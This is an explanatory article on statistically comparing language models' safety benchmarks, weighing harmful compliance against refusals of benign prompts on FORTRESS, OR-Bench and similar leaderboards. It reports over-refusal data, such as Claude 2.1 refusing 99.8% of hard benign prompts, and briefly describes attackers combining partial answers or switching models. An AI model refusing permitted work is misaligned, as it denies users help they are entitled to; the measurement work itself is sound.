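Harm often grows faster than the amount of detail, because the last steps of a recipe are what make the first ones usable. A damage function that rises ever more steeply is called convex. The second-order relation suited to harm requires agreement only among people whose damage functions are non-decreasing and convex. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) calls it the monotone convex order. To test it, take the average amount by which answers exceed each threshold, counting answers below the threshold as zero:

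E[max(*X*(A) − *t*, 0)] ≤ E[max(*X*(B) − *t*, 0)] for every *t*

In the example, A's average excess over a threshold *t* is 30 − *t* up to *t* = 30 and zero after that. B's is 0.3 × (100 − *t*), or 30 − 0.3*t*. They are equal at *t* = 0, and B's is larger at every higher threshold below 100, so A dominates at second order. For instance, if damage grows with the square of the detail given, A's expected damage is 0.3² = 0.09 and B's is 0.30.

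Textbook formulas for second-order dominance usually assume that high scores are good, as with investment returns. *Betting on Bets* (2026), which develops tests of stochastic dominance that stay valid as data arrive, associates the convex version with people who seek risk. With harm scores, that version describes people who are especially averse to severely harmful answers. A tester using standard software should therefore reverse the sign of the harm scores first.

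#### When harm does not grow this way

A is no longer preferable if a small part of the answer is enough to cause the full harm. An attacker who lacks only the name of one ingredient may get everything they need from 20% of the detail. A then causes the full harm every time, while B causes it only 30% of the time.

Harm that begins only with a complete answer still fits the assumption, because it is an extreme case of convex damage. A then never does any harm, while B does so in 30% of its answers. The assumption fails when an attacker can fill in the last part without help, so that the damage jumps from none to full at, say, 80% of the detail. A model that always gives 85% of the detail is then more dangerous than one that gives all of it in 85% of answers and none in the others, but the second-order test ranks the first as safer.

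Attackers can also combine answers. If A gives a different 30% of the detail each time, four answers could supply all of it. Four independent attempts on B would produce at least one complete answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But if A always gives the same 30%, asking again adds nothing, while ten attempts on B would produce at least one complete answer 97% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to ask for several answers to the same prompt and score them together.

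Switching between models also helps an attacker. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of their 26 models gave to each prompt, the average risk score was 89.0, compared with 78.05 for the worst single model. Combining parts of different answers could raise the score further.

The second-order test depends on the distances between scores. FORTRESS gives every question in a rubric equal weight, although a "yes" to a question about exact quantities may matter far more than a "yes" to one about the general method. Changing the weights could change which model dominates at second order.

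### Ranking models by their worst answers

The best-known, though now dated, application of these ideas to language models is *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which ranked five open models by how toxic their text was. The study used about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, collected ten completions of each from every model, and scored the text with six automatic measures, such as insult and threat. MPT 30B ranked least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The first-order and second-order rankings agreed. But Falcon moved from fourth place to second when the study scored each completion together with its prompt.

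Exact stochastic dominance is rare in a finite sample, so the method allows violations. It sorts each model's answers by score, squares the gaps between the two sorted lists, and finds what share of the total goes against the claim of dominance. In the 30% example, A is 30 points worse on 70% of the sorted answers and 70 points better on the rest:

Violation = (0.7 × 30²) / (0.7 × 30² + 0.3 × 70²) = 630 / 2,100 = 0.30

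A "almost" dominates B at first order with a tolerance of 0.4, but not with 0.25. The paper uses both tolerances. Its main rankings need no tolerance because they average each model's violations against all the others. This gives every model a rank, but no longer shows which pairs are incomparable.

In the same paper's comparison of 12 models on 5,000 instruction-following tasks, Flan-T5 ranked close to last under the stochastic orders but sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats others but not how badly it loses. A safety ranking based on win rates could hide rare but severely harmful answers in the same way.

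Several later papers build on this approach. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares models on several measures at once and accounts for how the measures vary together. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses first-order dominance during training to constrain the whole distribution of a model's harm costs, not just the average, relative to a reference model.

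*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a graded safety test needs. Its method combines numerical scores with ratings that have only an order, and it reports an undominated set instead of a full ranking. The paper applies the method to text quality, comparing human writing with five ways of generating text from one model, and finds that none of the five dominated the human writing. With only 50 prompts, the result would hold with at most one prompt that didn't fit the sampling assumptions. A safety version could combine rubric scores with ordered levels of refusal, but it would need many more prompts.

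*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) measures severe harm directly, using the average risk over each model's worst 5% of prompts as its main measure. Three judge models scored 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a lower risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the main measure (3.50 against 3.78) but a slightly higher average risk over all prompts (0.463 against 0.449). Second-order dominance requires a model to do at least as well on both, so on these figures neither model dominates the other.

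That is the only one of the 55 pairs that the two measures order differently. The paper argues that averages hide severe failures. They do hide how severe the failures are, but switching to the worst 5% barely changes the ranking. Abhishek and colleagues recommend grouping models into risk tiers where their confidence intervals overlap. They also warn that a low score may simply reflect refusals, but they have no benign refusal rate to check this against.

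### Answers that hedge but still help

Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models refuse fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially comply with at least 10% of them. A plain refusal rate doesn't separate these models from ones that help without reservation. Raising the partial-compliance cut-off to 12% would reduce the count to seven, because GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both partially comply with 11.5%.

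There is limited evidence that partial help reflects caution. Of the nine models' 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, the judges linked only 32.4% to a safety concern. Partial help and indirect refusals together also make up a larger share of answers to benign prompts (18.0%) than to dual-use ones (13.5%). Many of these answers may be incomplete for reasons unrelated to danger.

Nor does the label show how much harm a partial answer could do. Weidener and colleagues note that it covers everything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information, and they leave the grading of content to later work. Until someone does that, a reader can at least calculate how harmful partial answers would have to be to change a comparison. If a partial answer does *w* times the damage of a full one, the expected damage per 100 answers is

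Gemini 3.1 Pro: 16.2 + 64.3*w*

GPT-5.4 Mini: 32.8 + 21.3*w*

Gemini does less damage than GPT-5.4 Mini if *w* is below about 0.39, and DeepSeek R1 does less than GLM-5 if *w* is below about 0.78. Someone who considers a partial answer half as bad as a full one (*w* = 0.5) would therefore prefer GPT-5.4 Mini to Gemini and R1 to GLM-5.

Some developers now deliberately train models to give partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as OpenAI's safety policy allows. For illicit activity, the policy forbids "meaningful facilitation", which is an answer that materially lowers the barrier to harm. The model may give a general overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

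The researchers compared this training with ordinary refusal training in two otherwise similar models. On malicious requests about illicit activity, the new training produced slightly more unsafe answers, though the researchers judged the extra failures likely to be mild. If each answer is labeled only safe or unsafe, the older method is safer on these requests. The new model can't dominate the older one at first order, because more of its answers cross the lowest harm threshold, but it could still dominate at second order if its severe failures are rarer.

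To check this, a tester needs the share of all answers at each level of severity. Yuan and colleagues' main severity charts cover only the unsafe answers, so a model can score better on them just by adding mild failures. Their biology results avoid this problem because GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers in total than the older o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, so GPT-5 does better at both thresholds.

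### Grading benign answers the same way

If harmful answers receive partial scores, benign answers should too, because a partial answer to a harmless request is also a partial refusal. FORTRESS gives partial scores only to harmful answers. Suppose a model answers every prompt in full, so its risk score is 100 and its benign refusal rate is 0%. Its developer then makes it leave out half of every answer, harmful or benign. The risk score falls to 50 and the refusal rate stays at 0%, so the new version dominates, even though users lose half the help they wanted. If benign answers also received partial scores, the new version's benign refusal score would be 50, and neither version would dominate the other.

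Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale could supply the benign grades. An answer of no value, such as a flat refusal, scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. They apply the scale only to answers their judge has labelled safe, so two models' averages may cover different prompts. A dominance test should include a grade for every answer to the benign prompts.

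**Model A dominates model B by degrees if it exceeds every harm threshold no more often on harmful prompts, exceeds every refusal threshold no more often on benign prompts, and does strictly better at one threshold or more.**

The judge should grade what an answer leaves out and ignore its tone. A complete answer with three warnings counts as full help on a harmful prompt and as no refusal on a benign one.

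Comparisons on benign prompts should normally use the first-order test, because a missing part matters much more in some tasks than in others. Half of a history essay is still worth reading, but half of a computer program may not run.

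## What can be said about two models when neither dominates?

Dominance orders only 67 of the 325 pairs of models on the FORTRESS leaderboard. Choosing between the models in any of the other 258 pairs requires a further assumption. The weakest useful assumption is that a model's loss is a weighted sum of its two error rates, with the weights left unspecified.

### The exchange rate that flips the verdict

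On the leaderboard of Knight and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 has a risk score of 19.38 and refuses 5.05% of benign prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 and refuses 21.07%. Choosing Claude therefore lowers risk by 6.42 points and adds 16.02 points of refusals. If A is the model with less harm and B is the one with fewer refusals, then

Flip rate = [*r*(A) − *r*(B)] / [*h*(B) − *h*(A)] = 16.02 / 6.42 ≈ 2.5

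Claude is the better choice if the reader considers one point of risk worse than about 2.5 points of refusals, and o1 is better if the reader considers it less bad.

The question is easier to answer in terms of actual requests, using the cost formula given earlier. If one request in 100 is harmful, a rate of 2.5 means that one harmful answer is as bad as about 250 wrongful refusals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it means about 2,500. (Both figures treat a point of risk as one more harmful answer per 100 harmful requests, which is only roughly right.)

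The flip rate also has sampling error, which can be large. The gap in risk between o1 and Claude is 6.4 ± 3.7 points, so the flip rate could range from about 1.6 to 5.9 even if the refusal rates were exact.

#### When people agree on a range

People who can't agree on one exchange rate may still agree on a range, and then they only need to check its two ends. If one point of harm is worth *t* points of refusals, the difference in loss between A and B is

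*t* · [*h*(A) − *h*(B)] + [*r*(A) − *r*(B)]

This is a straight line in *t*, so if A has the lower loss at both ends of the range, it has the lower loss everywhere in between.

In one example from Provost and Fawcett, ordinary cases outnumber the important ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. One percentage point in the miss rate then matters as much as 2 to 5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate. The table applies that range to language models, along with a weaker assumption that sets no upper limit on the range. The counts are new calculations from the FORTRESS leaderboard and the tables of Cui and colleagues.

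| What one point of harm is worth | FORTRESS pairs ordered, of 325 | OR-Bench pairs ordered, of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything (ordinary dominance) | 67 (21%) | 70 (14%) |
| At least 1 point of refusals | 311 (96%) | 106 (21%) |
| Between 2 and 5 points of refusals | 321 (99%) | 323 (65%) |

On FORTRESS, nearly all the pairs in which neither model dominates can be ranked if a point of risk is at least as bad as a point of refusals. The models in most of these pairs differ far more in risk than in refusals, so only someone who cares very little about risk would reverse the ranking. Only 14 pairs have a flip rate above 1, and eight of those involve Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

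The same assumption resolves far fewer comparisons on OR-Bench, because refusal rates on its hard subset range from 3% to almost 100%. Each percentage point of refusals on that subset also represents a much smaller loss in ordinary use, because it exaggerates refusals. An exchange rate agreed for one set of prompts shouldn't be applied to another.

"At least 1" is also a strong assumption when harmful requests are rare, because it gives one harmful answer at least as much weight as hundreds of wrongful refusals, as J does. Many people would accept that weighting for nerve agents, but probably not for shoplifting tips.

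#### The best model at each rate

A buyer usually wants one model, not a ranking of all of them. For that purpose, the useful figures are the ranges of exchange rates over which each model has the lowest loss. On the FORTRESS leaderboard they are:

| One point of risk is worth | Model with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| More than 4.5 points of refusals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 1.06 to 4.5 points | o3 |
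| 0.5 to 1.06 points | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking |
| 0.04 to 0.5 points | Claude Opus 4 with thinking |
| 0.02 to 0.04 points | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Less than 0.02 points | DeepSeek R1 |

At a rate of 2.5, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are equally good and o3 is better than both, so the choice between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matters only to someone who can't use o3. Two of the eight undominated models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking, aren't the best for any value of the rate.

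On OR-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo has the lowest loss of all 32 models when a point of harmful compliance is weighted between about 0.5 and 24 times as heavily as a point of refusals, which covers most of the plausible range. Dominance can't rank it against 18 of the other 31 models, but a buyer with only a rough idea of how to weigh the two errors would still know to choose it.

### Could a coin do as well?

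A different approach asks whether a model's extra caution is better than chance. Any operator can make a model more cautious by refusing some requests at random. If the operator refuses each request with probability *q* and passes the rest to model B, the two error rates become

Harmful compliance = (1 − *q*) · *h*(B)

Benign refusals = *r*(B) + *q* · [1 − *r*(B)]

On OR-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo accepts 3.5% of toxic prompts and refuses 12.7% of the hard benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepts 3.0% and refuses 43.8%, so neither dominates. If GPT-4 Turbo's operator refused 14% of requests at random, it would also accept 3.0% of toxic prompts, but it would refuse only about 25% of benign ones. With the coin added, GPT-4 Turbo dominates Claude. (Cui and colleagues seem to have rounded Claude's 3.0% to a whole number. Their category figures imply about 3.4%, in which case an even smaller share of random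 refusals would be enough.)

The general condition follows from the two formulas. Let *k* = 1 − *q* be the share of requests that reach B. To do at least as well as A on harm, B needs *k* · *h*(B) ≤ *h*(A). To help with at least as many benign prompts, it needs *k* · [1 − *r*(B)] ≥ 1 − *r*(A). If A has less harm than B, some value of *k* meets both conditions exactly when

*h*(B) / [1 − *r*(B)] ≤ *h*(A) / [1 − *r*(A)]

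The same trick works in the other direction. An operator can make B more permissive by overriding some of its refusals at random, and this lets B match a model with fewer benign refusals exactly when

[1 − *h*(B)] / *r*(B) ≥ [1 − *h*(A)] / *r*(A)

If both inequalities hold, B with a suitable coin does at least as well as A on both rates.

Doctors call these two fractions likelihood ratios. The first, the negative likelihood ratio, is the rate at which a model helps with harmful prompts divided by the rate at which it helps with benign ones, so lower is better. The second, the positive likelihood ratio, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts divided by the refusal rate on benign ones, so higher is better.

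| | Negative ratio | Positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.040 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.053 | 2.2 |

On an ROC graph, both ratios are slopes. The positive ratio is the slope of the line from the corner where a model refuses nothing to the model's point. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* warns that many authors confuse this with the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The negative ratio is the slope of the line from the model's point to the opposite corner, where a model refuses everything. For model B, the two lines form the upper edge of the convex hull of its point and the two corners. Provost and Fawcett prove that using a weighted coin to choose between models can reach any point on such an edge, so B with a coin can match or beat every model on or below it.

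Some pairs remain incomparable even if we allow either model's answers to be changed at random. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020) uses likelihood ratios to compare rules that predict whether a crop needs treatment for disease. One rule correctly flags 83.3% of the crops that need treatment and clears 84.4% of the others, while a second flags only 39.0% but clears 99.0%. A higher positive ratio is better, and the second rule has the higher one (39 against 5.3). A lower negative ratio is better, and the first rule has the lower one (0.20 against 0.62). Randomly changing some of either rule's predictions therefore cannot make it match the other on both groups of crops.

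#### Blackwell's ordering

This comparison is a simple case of David Blackwell's classic result in statistics on when one experiment is more informative than another. An experiment, in this sense, can be any observation that bears on an unknown fact. Here the fact is whether a request is harmful, and the observation is whether the model refuses it.

*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) summarizes Blackwell's answer: one experiment is at least as informative as another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem or, equivalently, if adding noise to its results, such as by flipping a coin, can reproduce the other's. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and benign, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) adds that this order holds no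 matter how much worse one error is than the other.

Blackwell's order assumes that the decision-maker can adjust how they use the signal, but most people use a language model as it comes. Without the coin, GPT-4 Turbo accepts slightly more toxic prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so someone who considers one point of harm worse than about 60 points of refusals should still choose Claude. If they could add the coin, they should choose GPT-4 Turbo.

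#### Where the coin fails

On FORTRESS, no other model can beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding random refusals. To match Claude's risk score of 12.96, o1 would need to randomly refuse 33% of requests, and it would then refuse 36.5% of benign prompts, compared with Claude's 21.07%. The closest rival, o3, would refuse about 25% of benign prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very cautious on these prompts, but its refusals fall on harmful requests more often than random refusals would.

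Allowing random refusals settles only two of the 258 incomparable pairs on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4 with thinking beats Claude Sonnet 4, and Qwen 2.5 72B beats Mixtral 8x22B. Most FORTRESS models refuse few benign prompts, so a coin that refuses a third of all prompts would add far too many benign refusals. On OR-Bench, where many models already refuse most of the hard benign prompts, allowing both kinds of coin raises the number of ordered pairs from 70 to 138, although a few of these depend on rounding. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, then beats 23 models instead of 13.

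#### Nobody deploys random refusals

The obvious objection is that no company would deploy a chatbot that randomly refused one harmless question in seven, because users would be furious. The random refusals wouldn't provide much safety either, because an attacker could resend a refused request.

The objection is right about deployment, but the mixture is only a baseline for comparison. It sets the minimum a developer should gain from extra refusals. If a model refuses many more benign prompts than its rival and still does no better than the rival would by refusing extra prompts at random, its extra refusals are no evidence that it is better at recognising dangerous requests.

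Comparison with random refusal is also a lenient test for cautious models, because real safety methods work much better than refusing prompts at random. If the increases that Cui and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 Turbo are percentage points, their safety system prompt cut the share of toxic prompts it accepted from 38% to about 3%, and raised the share of hard benign prompts it refused from 13% to about 68%. To get the same reduction in harm from random refusals, it would have had to refuse about 93% of the hard benign prompts. A model that does worse than random refusal would probably do worse still against a rival with a better system prompt.

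### Building a full ranking

Some readers will want every model in order, which takes stronger assumptions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If all the input rankings agree on two options, the result agrees with them.
- The order of two options depends only on how the input rankings order those two.
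- The result doesn't simply copy one of the input rankings.

Dominance meets all three conditions but doesn't rank every pair of models. Ranking by harm alone violates the third condition. Each method below fails to meet some other requirement.

| Method | Added assumption | Can a third model change the order of two others? | Can it produce a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Models with equally long chains of better models above them are equally good | Yes | No |
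| Average position | Every ranking that fits the dominance order is equally likely | Yes | No |
| Average rank | One place on either rate is worth the same | Yes | No |
| Majority across categories | Every category and both errors count equally, whatever the size of the gap | No | Yes |
| Youden's J | One point of harm is worth one point of refusals | No | No |

#### Layers

The first layer is the undominated set. Removing it leaves a new undominated set, which becomes the second layer, and so on. This gives the same layers as the longest-chain method that Sankaran and colleagues describe. The FORTRESS leaderboard has five layers, with 8, 7, 4, 6 and 1 models.

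Qwen 2.5 72B is in the second layer and o3-mini is in the third, although o3-mini has a risk score of 30.05 and Qwen has one of 56.43. Qwen refuses 1.19% of benign prompts and o3-mini refuses 5.65%, so preferring Qwen would mean treating one percentage point of refusals as worth about six points of risk. Qwen is in a higher layer only because the longest chain of models above it, each dominating the next, is shorter than the one above o3-mini. If two models were added with both scores between those of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen, and one dominated the other, Qwen would drop to the fourth layer, below o3-mini, even though Qwen's and o3-mini's scores had not changed.

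#### Average position

Another method lists every complete ranking consistent with the dominance order and averages each model's position. Among the five open-weight models compared earlier, Llama 3.1 70B dominates Mixtral and the other pairs are incomparable. Of the 120 possible rankings, 60 put Llama 3.1 70B above Mixtral. Across those 60, the average position is 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, 4 for Mixtral, and 3 for each of the other three models.

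The three models in the middle have little in common. Llama 3.1 405B has a risk score of 22.65 and DeepSeek R1 has a score of 78.05, but the method gives them the same position because both are incomparable with every other model. It therefore treats incomparability as evidence that a model is average.

A developer could also exploit the average position by submitting worse versions of its own model. If the developer of Qwen 2.5 72B submitted two versions with the same refusal rate but risk scores of 65 and 70, Qwen would dominate both, and its average position would become 2.0, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B at 2.7.

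#### Average rank and majority

Many leaderboards rank the models separately on each measure and average the ranks. Take two invented models:

| | Harmful compliance | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% |

A and B each rank first on one rate and second on the other, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. Adding a third model with rates of 7% on harm and 30% on refusals breaks the tie. It ranks between A and B on harm and last on refusals, so B's average rank falls to 2.0 and A moves ahead. If the third model instead has rates of 20% on harm and 15% on refusals, B moves ahead. In each case A or B dominates the third model, so nobody would choose it, but including it determines which of the two ranks higher.

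Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how often adding a model to a real benchmark reverses the order of two others. They ranked language models on 57 exam subjects by accuracy, speed and output length. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

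Deciding each pair by a majority of the measures avoids the problem, because only the two models' own scores count. But majorities can run in a circle, and Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. With only two error rates a majority settles nothing, since each model in an incomparable pair wins once. With ten harm categories there are 20 rates to count, and OR-Bench then contains a cycle of its own (a new calculation from the tables of Cui and colleagues):

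- The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo beats Gemma 7B on 11 rates to 9.
- Gemma 7B beats Llama 3 70B on 12 rates to 6, with two ties.
- Llama 3 70B beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on 11 rates to 9.

Both 11–9 results depend on a single prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses one fewer benign prompt about hate than Gemma, and Llama accepts one fewer toxic prompt about illegal acts than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A majority count gives a one-prompt gap the same weight as a 50-point gap.

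Cycles are less common when the measures have some structure. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction, then the majorities of an odd number of measures give a consistent ranking. Across the combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tried, the majorities were consistent 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure fell to 81% for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, which conflict much as harm and refusals do.

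When the majorities aren't consistent, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OR-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo beats 30 of the other 31 models by majority and ties with Llama 3.1 70B. Each of these two models is better on ten rates, because GPT-4 Turbo does better on harm and Llama on refusals in every category.

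#### Youden's J

Ranking by J avoids both flips and cycles because it uses the sizes of the rates instead of the models' ranks. It fixes the exchange rate at 1, so its ordering is decisive only for readers who accept that rate.

J can also give very different models the same score, which is why *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management* calls the index "degenerate". On Weidener and colleagues' leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 and Amazon Nova Pro both have a J of 0.09, although Kimi K2.6 refuses 91% of benign prompts and Nova Pro refuses none of them and only 9% of the dangerous ones.

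#### Leaving the gaps in

A tester can also summarise many tests while leaving some pairs unranked. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems, judging each by its speed and the quality of its result. They left a pair unranked if one algorithm was faster and the other gave a better result. This gave a partial order for each problem, and they scored each order by how typical it was of the eight. The scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.65, and the lowest came from a problem that used the text of *War and Peace* and an older type of network.

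The same method could treat each harm category or prompt set as one problem. It would show which partial order of the models is most typical and which categories produce an unusual one.

### Do extreme models look too respectable?

Claude 2.1 refuses 99.8% of the hard benign prompts on OR-Bench, yet it is in the undominated set with GPT-4 Turbo. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1 is undominated on FORTRESS despite its very high risk score. One could reasonably object that a test shouldn't group such models with the best ones.

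Being undominated doesn't show that a model is good, so presenting the undominated set as a list of recommended models is misleading. The layer method has the same problem because it puts Claude 2.1 and DeepSeek R1 in first place on their respective benchmarks.

The exchange rate between harm and refusals shows how unusual someone's priorities would have to be to choose an extreme model. On OR-Bench, Claude 2.1 has the lowest loss only if a point of harm counts more than about 30 times as much as a point of refusals. On FORTRESS, DeepSeek R1 has the lowest loss only if a point of refusals counts more than about 50 times as much as a point of risk.

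Blackwell's ordering puts a model that refuses everything and a model that obeys everything at the very bottom, below every model that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones at all. This is because the operator of any model can imitate either one by refusing every request or obeying every request. On the printed figures, Claude 2.1 ranks above these two because it helped with a few benign prompts and no toxic ones. This is very weak evidence that it can tell them apart, since a model that ignored the content of each prompt and helped with 0.2% of them at random would have more than a one in five chance of accepting no toxic prompts.

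A buyer who wants to exclude extreme models without choosing an exchange rate can set a ceiling on one error and minimise the other. Provost and Fawcett discuss this rule, which is called the Neyman–Pearson criterion. A ceiling of 10% on benign refusals excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from the FORTRESS leaderboard, and o3 has the lowest risk score of the remaining 24 models. Choosing the ceiling is also a value judgement, and a model that refuses 10.1% of benign prompts is excluded however safe it is. But most operators probably find it easier to say how many refusals their users will tolerate than how many refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.
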